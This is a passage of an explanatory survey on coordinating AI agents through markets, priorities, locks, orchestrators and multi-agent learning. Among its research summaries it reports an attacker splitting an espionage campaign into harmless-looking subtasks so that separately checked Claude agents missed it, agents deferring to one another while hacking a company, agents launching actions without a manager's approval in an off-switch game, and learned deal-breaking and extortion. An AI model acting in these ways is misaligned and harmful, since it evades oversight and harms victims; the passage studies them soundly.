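A central planner that knows every agent's values can find the best allocation directly, but there may be no planner that controls all the resources. Lovén, Saleh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Service Markets Across the Computing Continuum*, give the example of a traffic-alert service that processes camera images on a city's machines and then uses a model in a company's cloud. The images must stay on the city's systems, and neither the city nor the company will hand over control of its capacity. They ask when prices can match a central planner at coordinating the agents that use such services.

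Serving the highest bids first always gives the highest total value if, for any two machines, the groups of services that need them don't overlap or one group contains the other. Market prices exist that support this allocation, and VCG payments make honest bidding each agent's best strategy.

Serving the highest bid first can fail when services partly overlap in the machines they need. Suppose service 1 needs one machine, service 3 needs another, and service 2 needs both, and each machine can handle one request. Agents bid 6 for service 1, 10 for service 2 and 6 for service 3. Serving the highest bid first gives a total of 10, while serving 1 and 3 together would give 12. If the operator still calculated VCG payments from this method, the winner would pay 12 for a service it values at 10, and so lose 2 by bidding honestly.

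In the researchers' simulations, a single overlap of this kind made the market miss the best allocation in 14.7% of rounds under high load. The market always found the best allocation when no lists partly overlapped. One remedy is an intermediary that packages the overlapping services and offers only combinations it can always deliver. This restored exact results but admitted fewer tasks.

Matching the planner also depends on agents reporting honestly. Posted prices, which an agent can only accept or refuse, don't need such reports and can do as well as the market. The researchers' tuned market did better than posted prices at medium load, but a posted price that responded to demand beat it in four of six high-load settings. An operator with a busy system may therefore prefer to adjust a posted price instead of collecting bids.

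The guarantee assumes that each task needs at most one packaged service and that an agent's tasks do not share a budget. It applies to one round at a time and does not cover groups of agents that coordinate their lies.

### When the operator cheats

So far the operator has applied the rule honestly, but an operator that keeps the payments has a reason to break it. In the second-price auction, it could invent a bid of 9.90, and B would pay 9.90 instead of 6 with no way to detect the fake bid.

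Lovén, Gujar and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets*, treat the operator as another strategic player. They call a mechanism credible if the operator can't profit from a deviation that no single agent could detect. In markets where agents compete for shared capacity, they proved that no one-shot sealed-bid auction can be credible, make honesty each agent's best strategy and earn the operator as much as possible. Giving up one property can secure the others:

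| Auction | Honesty is best | Credible | Highest revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed bids with revenue-maximising prices | Yes | No | Yes |
| Public ascending auction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Winners pay their own bids, with a minimum price | No | Yes | Yes, if the bidders are alike |

In simulations where capacity was scarce, fake bids raised the operator's revenue by about 0.9% to 2.2% of the total value. The best fake bid was just too low to win, so it took no capacity from anyone but raised the price for every winner competing for the same capacity. The total value did not fall, so an agent looking only at efficiency would not notice the fake bids.

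One remedy is to hold the auction in public, with every message tied to a registered bidder. The checks caught all six kinds of cheating the researchers tried, but without the register, fake bidders went undetected every time. The other remedy is to pay the operator a fixed fee for each unit delivered and send the agents' payments directly to the owners of the resources. This works only if the operator gets no share of the payments, because any commission based on price, however small, gives it a reason to raise prices.

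Owners can also cheat by hiding part of their capacity, which sometimes earns them more if they receive a share of what agents pay for their machines. Neither a public auction nor a fixed fee for the operator prevents this.

### Do language models bid truthfully?

Early language models often failed to bid their true value even when that was their best strategy. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models in seven kinds of auction. People tend to bid too much in second-price auctions, but GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama-3-8B mostly bid too little. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly its true value.

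The design of the auction can correct many of these errors. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, compared sealed second-price bids with an ascending clock. The clock raises the price in steps of $0.50, and each agent only has to say whether it will stay or leave. The last agent left wins and pays the price at which the previous one left, so the incentives are the same. Each auction had three bidders, with values between $0 and $49. On average, bids differed from true values by:

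| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

Underbidding in a second-price auction can make a bidder lose, but it can't lower the price it pays if it wins. If B valued an hour at 10 but bid only 4.7, A would win it with an honest bid of 6, and the total value would fall by 4.

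The clock probably helps because an agent can see at each step that staying in is safe while the price is below its value. With a sealed bid, it has to imagine what would happen under many possible rival bids. Laying out those cases in the prompt roughly halved the errors, while asking agents to think about their opponents' beliefs made play worse overall. Better bids did not come with better explanations, so an operator should test agents by their bids rather than by how well they describe the rules.

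The researchers chose these older models because they still made mistakes. More capable models were already close to honest bidding, so the clock could do little to improve their bids.

Information about rivals can change how agents bid even when it shouldn't. In *InfoBid* (2025), agents in a second-price auction bid their exact estimated values when they had full information. Bidders with high values tended to bid too little when the auctioneer grouped them together and told them about their relative position. By contrast, the agents in Erdogan and colleagues' disclosure experiment had a reason to misstate their values, because each agent's offer affected the price.

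Models can also misreport when no money changes hands. Zhu and colleagues tested models on deferred acceptance, a procedure for assigning students to schools in which each student's best strategy is to rank schools honestly. Models from all four families sometimes submitted false rankings. Explaining that a rejection only moves the application to the next choice reduced the average error from 4.2% to 0.2%.

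An agent can also bid what it believes an item is worth to its principal and be wrong, as happened in Anthropic's book market when agents misjudged their owners' tastes. Under VCG, such a mistake distorts the allocation just as a lie would.

### Auctions where honesty is not the best strategy

Many markets use first-price auctions, in which the winner pays its own bid. An agent that bids its full value gains nothing by winning, so it has to guess how far below that value to bid. Suppose an hour is worth 10 to B and 6 to A. If B bids 5 and A bids 5.5, A wins, and the total value is 4 lower than if B had won.

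*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets* (2026) examines how much value first-price auctions can lose when AI agents bid to answer users' prompts. A standard result guarantees that these auctions achieve at least 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the highest possible value at equilibrium. Agents that are still learning to bid, or that follow simple rules of thumb, may do much worse or better than at equilibrium.

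The way agents learn can greatly affect how well an auction market performs. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), agents bid for successive steps of a research task. With the same first-price rule and model, the market's performance score was 73.4 with one learning method and 40.0 with another.

In a double auction, buyers and sellers both make offers and trade when their prices meet. Human traders in laboratory experiments usually approach the price at which supply equals demand. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) found that language-model traders converged on that price only partially, even in the best cases, and less well than people do. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) found that model-based bidding made a simulated electricity market more efficient than two simpler methods did, but that sellers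 gradually pushed prices above the Nash equilibrium when every trader bid this way.

The proofs by Lovén and colleagues treat each round separately, so they don't show what happens when agents and operators both learn from earlier rounds. *AI-Farol* (2026) simulates this with a bar that sets a price and customers who decide each evening whether to go. One bar kept a fixed, high price for 1,000 rounds. Customers correctly learned that the price and the crowding made a visit rarely worthwhile, and too few kept coming to cover the bar's costs. The bar failed because it never changed its price. An operator that posts a price for machine time should likewise lower it when agents stop buying, even if the price once suited them.

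## Hierarchical control: priorities, locks and managing agents

Pricing requires bidders with money and an operator that keeps adjusting the prices. An operator with authority over the machine can instead decide who goes first.

### Fixed priority

The simplest hierarchy is a fixed order of priority. The agent at the top takes what it wants, and the next agent chooses from what is left. In the machine-hours example, both agents want all ten hours, because even B's last hour is worth 2 to it. The total value is 60 if A ranks first and 52 if B does. Both orders do worse than an equal split, which gives 72, and the best division, which gives 76.

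In return, the operator gets an immediate decision without asking anyone for information. A and B can't gain by lying about their values, because the rule ignores those values. The loss also depends on how many hours the top agent wants. If hours beyond the fourth were worth nothing to B, it would take four and leave six for A, and putting B first would produce the full 76.

An operator can get the same result in the original example by giving B priority for only four hours. B then has no reason to use its priority on work that can wait, but the operator has to know that four hours is the right amount.

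Priority can also leave a low-ranked agent waiting forever if more important work keeps arriving. Schedulers often prevent this by raising a job's rank the longer it waits.

### Locks and deadlock

A lock gives one agent exclusive use of a resource until that agent releases it. If two agents need to edit the same configuration file, the second has to wait for the first to finish, so neither overwrites the other's work. Locks work without anyone ranking the agents, but only if the agents can't override them, which would have been a problem in Anthropic's turf war, where every agent had administrator rights.

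Locks can cause a deadlock, in which agents wait for each other and none can continue. Suppose A has locked the file and needs the database, while B has locked the database and needs the file. A deadlock like this requires four conditions:

- Mutual exclusion: only one agent can use each resource at a time.
- Hold and wait: an agent keeps what it has while it waits for more.
- No preemption: nobody can take a resource away from the agent that holds it.
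- Circular wait: each agent in a circle is waiting for something the next one holds.

Removing any one of these conditions prevents deadlock, but each remedy has a drawback. Agents can work on separate copies of the file, but someone then has to merge them. They can request everything they need at once, but this ties up resources they won't use until later. A time limit on locks can interrupt half-finished work, and two agents running the same model may release their locks, wait equally long and block each other again.

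Numbering the resources often takes less work. If every agent must take lower-numbered resources first, agents can't end up waiting for each other in a circle, because the agent holding the highest-numbered resource in the circle would have to be waiting for a lower-numbered one, which the rule forbids.

Locks and priorities can also interfere with each other. Suppose a low-priority agent has locked a database that a high-priority agent needs, and the low-priority agent needs one more minute of processor time to finish. A medium-priority agent then takes the processor for an hour. The high-priority agent waits 61 minutes, mostly for an agent with lower priority. Engineers call this priority inversion. The usual remedy is to give the low-priority agent the high-priority agent's priority until it releases the lock, which cuts the wait to one minute.

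### Dining philosophers

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra described deadlock in the 1960s with a puzzle about philosophers at a round table. There is one fork between each pair of neighbours, and a philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up the fork on their left, nobody can eat.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *DPBench*, gave this problem to language models, with five copies of the same model at the table. At each step, an agent could take a fork, put its forks down or wait. The agents either all moved at once or took turns. Each rate below comes from 20 or 30 episodes:

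| Agent | Deadlock when all move at once | Deadlock when they take turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0.0% |
| Random moves | 13.3% | 0.0% |

When all the agents moved at once, every model deadlocked more often than a program making random moves, although GPT-5.2's difference could be due to chance. Copies of a model tend to reach for the fork on the same side, unlike random movers. The benchmark recorded a deadlock as soon as all the forks were taken and no agent had two, even though the agents could still have put their forks down.

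It also counted episodes that ran out of time as deadlocks, which explains Claude's result when the agents took turns. In that condition, about 36% of Claude's actions in deadlocked episodes were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini in its successful ones. The Claude agents failed more because they hesitated to eat than because they were stuck in a circular wait.

The researchers then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had deadlocked most often when all the agents moved at once:

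| Change | Deadlock | Meals per step, whole table |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 0.146 |
| One round of messages before each move | 86.7% | 0.141 |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0.0% | 0.557 |
| Instruction to vary when they reach for a fork | 0.0% | 0.275 |
| Instruction on which fork to take first | 0.0% | 0.733 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 10.0% | 1.111 |

The most productive instruction at the five-seat table told even-numbered philosophers to take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. Some neighbours then reach for the same fork, and the one that fails to get it leaves its other fork free. The instruction added no model calls, while three rounds of messages required four to five times as many. Each of these fixes had only 20 episodes, so a result of zero deadlocks is compatible with a true deadlock rate as high as 16%. Still, a good rule from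 above can evidently replace a lot of discussion when agents have no real conflict of interest.

Agents can avoid deadlock without getting any work done. *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), a follow-up with slightly different rules, found deadlock rates of 10% for Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53% for GPT-5.4. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of episodes but never ate a meal. It scored 0.827 on the researchers' combined measure, ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 0.676, because the measure gave a large bonus for avoiding deadlock. An operator should therefore count finished jobs as well as deadlocks.

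### Robots in a corridor

Robot path planning shows what a superior can achieve when it knows everything it needs. Sharon, Stern and colleagues (2015) define the problem as finding a path for each agent from its start to its goal so that no two agents collide. The planner usually also tries to keep total travel time low.

Suppose a corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5, and is one robot wide. A passing bay beside cell 3 has room for one robot. Robot 1 has to get from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot 2 from cell 5 to cell 1. At each step, a robot can move to a neighbouring cell or wait, but two robots can't occupy the same cell or swap places.

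Under prioritised planning, the top robot takes its shortest path and the others plan around it. If robot 1 is first, it drives straight through and enters cell 3 at step 2. Robot 2 can't reach cell 3 before then, so it can't get into the bay in time and has to back up towards cell 5. Robot 1 is going to stop there, so robot 2 has no valid path. Putting robot 2 first fails in the same way, so neither order produces a solution, although one exists.

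Ma, Harabor and colleagues (2018), in *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding*, proved that some solvable problems can't be solved with any priority order and that others can be solved with only one. In their example where only one order works, robot 2 starts in the middle of a corridor, next to a bay, and has to move one cell towards robot 1. If robot 2 plans first, it permanently blocks robot 1's way. If robot 1 plans first, robot 2 waits in the bay until robot 1 has passed.

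Any priority order works if every robot can wait at its start and its goal without blocking anyone, because the robots can then travel one at a time. A warehouse designer can make this possible by keeping parking places out of the aisles.

### Conflict-based search

*Conflict-based search* resolves clashes one at a time instead of ranking the robots. As *Conflict-based Search for Optimal Multi-agent Pathfinding* explains, it also avoids treating all the robots as one giant robot, which would mean searching through every combination of their positions. It works like this:

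1. Find the shortest path for each robot as if it were alone.
2. Look for a clash. If there is none, the plan is finished.
3. Make two copies of the plan. In one, ban the first robot from the place and time of the clash. In the other, ban the second robot.
4. In each copy, find a new shortest path for the banned robot only.
5. Take the unfinished copy with the lowest total travel time and return to step 2.

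In the corridor, the search starts like this and eventually reaches the plan in the last row:

| New ban | Robot 1's path | Robot 2's path | Total steps | Clash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1–2–3–4–5 | 5–4–3–2–1 | 8 | Both in cell 3 at step 2 |
| Robot 1 not in cell 3 at step 2 | 1–2–2–3–4–5 | 5–4–3–2–1 | 9 | They swap cells 2 and 3 |
| Robot 2 not in cell 3 at step 2 | 1–2–3–4–5 | 5–4–4–3–2–1 | 9 | They swap cells 3 and 4 |
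| After further bans | 1–2–3–bay–3–4–5 | 5–4–4–3–2–1 | 11 | None |

In the final plan, robot 2 waits one step so that robot 1 can reach the bay, and robot 1 then waits for robot 2 to pass. A fixed ranking can't produce this plan because each robot has to give way once.

The finished plan always has the lowest possible total. A valid plan can't have both robots in the same place at the same time, so it obeys at least one of the two bans, and splitting the plan never discards every good solution. Bans never shorten a path, so when the copy with the lowest total has no clash, none of the others can lead to a lower total.

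The drawback is that the number of copies can double with every clash, so ten clashes in a row could produce 1,024. Corridors are especially bad, because making a robot wait one more step often moves the clash to the next cell. *Pairwise Symmetry Reasoning for Multi-Agent Path Finding Search* (2021) describes a remedy that bans a robot from the far end of a corridor for a range of times long enough for the other robot to get out. In one of its examples, this settles the clash with a single split.

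Ma and colleagues' *Priority-Based Search* ranks two robots only when their paths clash, and tries the opposite ranking if the first does not lead to a solution. It solved problems with 600 robots in less than a minute when the robots had safe places to wait. But *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) notes that priority-based searches can miss existing solutions and do not guarantee the lowest cost.

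All these methods assume that the planner has each robot's goal and that a one-step delay is equally bad for every robot. If rival firms owned the robots, each firm would have a reason to claim that its own robot's task was more urgent.

### Orchestrators compared with teams of equals

An orchestrator divides up the task, decides which agents wait, and checks the results. It is therefore involved from the start, unlike an arbiter called in only for disputes.

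Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with several kinds of team on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In centralised teams, an orchestrator directed the other agents. In decentralised teams, the agents debated until they reached a consensus. Every arrangement had the same total computing budget. The table shows the average success rate on five of the six sets:

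| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | 34.7% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

On the sixth set, which involved working at a computer's command line, centralised teams succeeded 27.8% of the time and single agents 34.4%.

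The task mattered much more than whether the team had a boss. Financial analysis divides easily. One agent could read company filings while others followed the news and studied operations, and the orchestrator then combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were short sequences of steps. A single agent could make a stone wall in three turns, but a centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which all the agents could already see.

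Centralised teams did contain errors better. Kim and colleagues estimated the extra work caused by coordination failures, relative to a single agent, at a factor of 4.4 for centralised teams, 7.8 for decentralised ones and 17.2 for agents that worked separately and had their answers combined unchecked. The effect on results was much smaller, with teams failing tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Error amplification also did not significantly predict performance once the researchers accounted for the other differences between teams.

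Their most reliable finding was that extra agents help less when a single agent already does well. They put the threshold at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. The models they tested are now old, and newer ones will pass that threshold on more tasks, so a team may be worth using on fewer of them.

A larger limitation for conflict resolution is that all the agents in a team had the same goal. The study therefore shows how well an orchestrator coordinates cooperative agents, not how well it settles disputes between agents with different goals.

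Giving an agent a title seems to achieve little. In Anthropic's game-building experiment, one of three prompts named a chief executive and told the other agents to take assignments from it. Another specified which teams to form, and the basic one let the agents organise themselves. The choice of prompt made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran too fast for people to play and had baffling controls. The published comparisons of models average over the three prompts, so they could hide a small benefit from the hierarchy.

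### What the subordinates know

An orchestrator can impose the 6–4 split of machine-hours, but it still needs to know that this split is best. If it relies on what A and B report, B can claim that all its work is urgent, just as it could with a trusting arbiter.

An orchestrator that belongs to the agents' owner has an advantage because it can inspect their files and logs. It doesn't need to check every claim. In the example, B gets 40 by being honest and 52 by claiming all ten hours. Suppose the orchestrator checks B's claim with probability *p* and gives B nothing if it finds a lie. Lying then gets B 52(1 − *p*) on average, which is less than 40 if *p* is above about 23%. Checking one claim in four is therefore enough if checks reliably reveal lies and the orchestrator carries out the punishment.

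A superior can also look for contradictions between reports. Anthropic tested this with an agent that made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar, but nobody warned it that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%.

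Honest subordinates can also fail to pass on what matters. In another Anthropic test, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while facts that only individual agents knew favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, and groups running on the other models only 17–36%. This supports having a superior collect all the evidence before deciding, provided it asks the agents for their facts and not just their recommendations, since all four may recommend the same wrong option.

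### Overload and capture

Every report sent to an orchestrator takes up some of its limited attention. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams averaged 27.7 turns per task, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. The trend they fitted to all their teams predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, although that is well beyond the team sizes in their main experiment. Passing disputes to a person creates a tighter bottleneck. If 80 agents each raise one question an hour and each answer takes five minutes, the person needs 400 minutes to answer an hour's questions.

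Using a stronger model as the orchestrator may not be the best remedy. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on the web research tasks, strong workers under a weak orchestrator did better than weak workers under a strong one, for all three companies' models. An orchestrator with strong workers can probably leave more decisions to them, which gives it fewer chances to make mistakes.

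An orchestrator that is mistaken or controlled by an attacker can misdirect the whole team. Anderson describes how the hacking group GTG-1002 used Claude for an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude divide the operation into harmless-looking tasks, then assigned them to other Claude agents, none of which saw the whole plan. Checking each subordinate's work separately did not reveal the attack.

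More obedient agents would not have helped. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator contributed to a later incident, in which its agents deferred to one another while hacking another company together. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which lets its legitimate principals correct it or shut it down, from a submissive one, which obeys anybody. Developers do not yet know how to reliably build corrigible agents without making them somewhat submissive too.

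### When agents stop waiting for approval

Even a well-informed human superior has little control over agents that act before asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017) examines when a single agent would leave a person in control. The agent can act, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose it thinks an action is equally likely to leave the person 6 points better off or 4 points worse off. Acting is worth 1 point on average, while waiting is worth 3, because a sensible person will approve the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. An agent that is unsure what the person wants therefore has a reason to wait.

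People make mistakes, which makes waiting less attractive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculated how confident an agent must be before it stops waiting. If its estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and *β* measures how error-prone the person is, the agent waits as long as

|*μ*| ≤ *σ*² ÷ (2*β*).

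With *σ* and *β* both equal to 1, it waits if *μ* is between −0.5 and 0.5.

Agrawal and colleagues then showed that two agents that would each wait if the other were switched off may both refuse to wait when they are together. In their example, each agent controls one advertising campaign, and the same marketing manager oversees both. If both campaigns run, they share one budget, with 40% going to campaign 1 and 60% to campaign 2. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other to lose 0.48. "Act" means launching a campaign without the manager's approval. The payoffs each agent expects, with agent 1's first, are:

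| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers to wait, by 0.49 to 0.48. If agent 2 waits, agent 1 prefers to launch its campaign, by 0.41 to 0.39, because the manager might otherwise run only the campaign that agent 1 thinks is bad. If agent 1 launches, agent 2 does better by launching too. The only equilibrium in which neither agent chooses at random is for both to launch, although both expect to do better if they both wait.

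Both agents want the company to make money, so the failure comes from their different beliefs, not from selfishness. The failure also depends on the shared budget. Agrawal and colleagues proved that if the combined value of the two actions is the sum of their separate values, agents that would wait alone will also wait together. Separate budgets could therefore help if the campaigns did not compete for customers.

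The margins in the example are tiny, because each agent's estimate of 0.48 is just below the limit of 0.5 at which it would stop waiting even on its own. Agrawal and colleagues report the same failure with many other ways of combining the two values. But the model assumes agents can act without approval. If the advertising account accepted only campaigns that the manager had signed, the agents' wish to go first would make no difference.

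### No common superior

The marketing manager could at least settle the matter for both agents. Agents from different companies or governments may have nobody above them who can do so. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues imagine two nations whose AI systems detect the same threat to undersea cables. Each system can respond at once or wait for its own government:

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits |
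|---|---|---|
| System 1 acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 |
| System 1 waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 |

It is an equilibrium for both systems to wait, and also for both to act. If *q* is the chance that the other system waits, the expected payoff is 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) for waiting and 4*q* + 3(1 − *q*) for acting, so waiting is better if *q* is above one third. Each government may have full authority over its own system and still get the worse outcome, because it can't give orders to the other. A hotline between the governments, or a way to verify that the other system needs approval, could make both more willing to wait.

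Agents with separate principals can still be subject to a common authority over a particular resource. The company that runs a shared machine can enforce a queue, a lock or a time limit on every job, whoever sent it, even if it has no authority over the agents themselves. But it can't stop two agents from coming into conflict elsewhere, and its own interests may affect the rules it sets.

If nobody controls the contested resource, each agent can refer the conflict to its own principal, and the principals then have to negotiate or go to court. The same difficulty can arise inside a single agent that has several principals. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* treats whose interests take precedence as a governance question, which technical methods alone can't settle. Until the people involved answer it, an orchestrator can enforce an order of priority but has no neutral basis for choosing one.

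## What multi-agent reinforcement learning has shown

A contract or an orchestrator may work well at first and then fail as the agents adapt to it. Researchers can study this adaptation with multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL). Each agent has a policy, a rule that turns what it observes into an action, and training adjusts the policy to earn more reward. Agents can therefore learn to bargain, obey or fight without being programmed to do so.

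### Why independent learners defect

An independent learner adjusts its own policy and treats the other agents as part of its environment. In the disk example, deleting temporary files costs an agent 1 and is worth 2 to the other. If A cooperates with probability *p* and B with probability *q*, A's average payoff is

1 + 2*q* − *p*.

A controls only *p*, and raising *p* lowers A's payoff whatever B does. A therefore learns to cooperate less, and so does B. If both start by cooperating half the time, each gets 1.5 per round, and this falls to 1 as they learn. *CoopEval* cites research on this tendency from as early as 1996.

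Repeated play does not automatically lead to cooperation. At the start of training, agents A and B both act almost at random, so B is as likely to cooperate after A defects as after A cooperates. Defection therefore goes unpunished, and both agents can learn to defect before either learns to reciprocate.

Learning also makes the environment unstable. Some standard algorithms provably find the best policy for a single agent, given enough experience, but the proofs assume that the environment follows fixed rules. If B is learning too, its behavior changes, and A's past experience no longer reflects how B acts.

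Suppose an inspector learns how often to check B's claims while B learns how often to lie. When B lies more, the inspector benefits from checking more. B then benefits from lying less, which makes checking less useful. In a simple model, let *x* and *y* be how far the rates of checking and lying are above their equilibrium values. At each step, *x* rises by *ηy* and *y* falls by *ηx*, where *η* is the size of the learning step. The squared distance from equilibrium, *x*² + *y*², is then multiplied by 1 + *η*² at each step, so the agents spiral away from equilibrium. With *η* = 0.1, their distance from it grows by about 64% in 100 steps.

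### Two early experiments on scarcity

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, studied conflicts that unfold over many moves. In their Gathering game, two agents collected apples that grew back after a delay. Each agent could fire a beam, and two hits removed the other agent from the game for a while. Firing earned no reward, so an agent benefited from it only by having the apples to itself while the other was out.

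Agents rarely fired when trained with plentiful apples but fired often when trained with scarce ones. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards were also more aggressive, because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. This differs from the grim trigger rule, under which giving more weight to future rewards supports cooperation.

In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves hunted one prey and earned more if both were nearby when it was caught. Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. The researchers suggest that larger networks help agents learn the more complicated behaviour, which was attacking in Gathering and hunting together in Wolfpack.

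In *A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model of Common-Pool Resource Appropriation* (2017), Pérolat, Leibo and colleagues put twelve independent learners in a shared orchard. Apples grew back faster when other apples were nearby and never grew back in a patch that agents had picked bare. The agents could use a beam to temporarily remove one another.

At first the agents wandered and picked few apples. They then learned to pick quickly and stripped the orchard, so the total harvest fell. Later they learned to use the beam on rivals, which left fewer agents picking at any time and let the apples recover. On maps with walls, some agents could defend a patch with a narrow entrance, which protected the apples but made the rewards less equal. The agents had solved part of the resource problem by force, but an operator who looked only at the harvest would have seen just the improvement.

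### Learning to negotiate

These agents could not make offers. In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) gave two agents a set of items to divide. Each agent had its own private value for each type of item. The agents took turns making offers for a random number of rounds, which made it harder to gain an advantage by making the last offer. If they did not agree, both got nothing.

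The agents could communicate through formal proposals, which took effect if the other agent accepted them, and through strings of symbols with no fixed meaning or binding force. Self-interested agents learned to divide the items fairly with formal proposals but could not use the symbols effectively. Such agents have a reason to mislead, so a listener has little reason to learn what their symbols mean. Agents rewarded for their joint payoff did learn to use the symbols. In a further test, one agent faced partners that differed in the weight they gave the joint payoff, and it negotiated better when it could identify each partner.

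Agents also have to keep their agreements. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, studied this in a seven-player game of conquest where everybody moves simultaneously. They started with agents that had learned to play without communicating and added a program that let them agree to restrict their next moves. The agents simulated the results of possible agreements, and one version of the program used Nash's bargaining solution to choose an agreement.

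Agents that could negotiate beat those that could not, but they were vulnerable to agents that broke agreements. The most damaging of these accepted an agreement, assumed its partner would keep it, and chose the best move against that partner.

The researchers tried two defences. Some agents stopped negotiating with a deal-breaker for the rest of the game. Others also tried to worsen the deal-breaker's position, even when this hurt their own. This second response greatly reduced the advantage of breaking agreements. The researchers programmed the punishment, but the deal-breakers learned when to cheat. Against punishers, they learned to keep most agreements and cheat mainly late in the game, when the gain was large and the victim could do little to retaliate. This resembles the last-round problem in a repeated prisoner's dilemma.

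### Opponent shaping

An agent might learn to reciprocate without a programmed punishment if it considered how its behaviour affects what others learn. Researchers call this opponent shaping. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2018) introduced a well-known method, LOLA.

Let *a* and *b* be numbers that determine the two agents' policies. An independent learner changes *a* to raise its own payoff *V*<sub>A</sub>(*a*, *b*) and treats *b* as fixed. A LOLA agent instead tries to raise

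*V*<sub>A</sub>(*a*, *b* + Δ*b*),

where Δ*b* is the step B is about to take to improve its own payoff. This adds a second effect to A's calculation, namely how much *a* changes B's next step, multiplied by how much that step is worth to A.

In the disk example, suppose A always defects after B defects, and cooperates with probability *r* after B cooperates. B cooperates with probability *q*. Over many rounds, A cooperates *rq* of the time, so the average payoffs are

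*V*<sub>A</sub> = 1 + 2*q* − *rq*

*V*<sub>B</sub> = 1 + 2*rq* − *q*.

An independent A sees only that raising *r* costs it *q*, so it reciprocates less and less. But B's payoff changes by 2*r* − 1 for each unit of *q*, so B will learn to cooperate if *r* is above one half. If B's learning step is *η* times this number, LOLA changes *r* in proportion to

−*q* + 2*η*(2 − *r*).

When *q* and *r* are both one half, this is −0.5 + 3*η*. A therefore reciprocates more if *η* is above one sixth, because it then gains more from B's extra cooperation than it loses by rewarding it.

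In the experiments, independent learners mostly defected in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, while pairs of LOLA agents often learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat. LOLA agents also settled at the equilibrium of a game with the same circular incentives as the inspector's game.

LOLA has to know or estimate how the other agent learns. When two LOLA agents interact, each wrongly assumes that the other is an ordinary independent learner. A more serious problem is that an agent can use shaping to take more for itself. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, trained an agent over the whole course of its opponent's learning. Against an independent learner, the agent discovered extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation the opponent's best response but gives the agent most of the gains. When two such agents trained together, however, they reached good joint results.

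*Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) simplifies opponent shaping. An action's advantage is how much better it turns out than the agent's average result in the same situation. Ordinary training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely. Advantage Alignment instead scores each action by

own advantage + weight × own past advantages × other agent's advantage.

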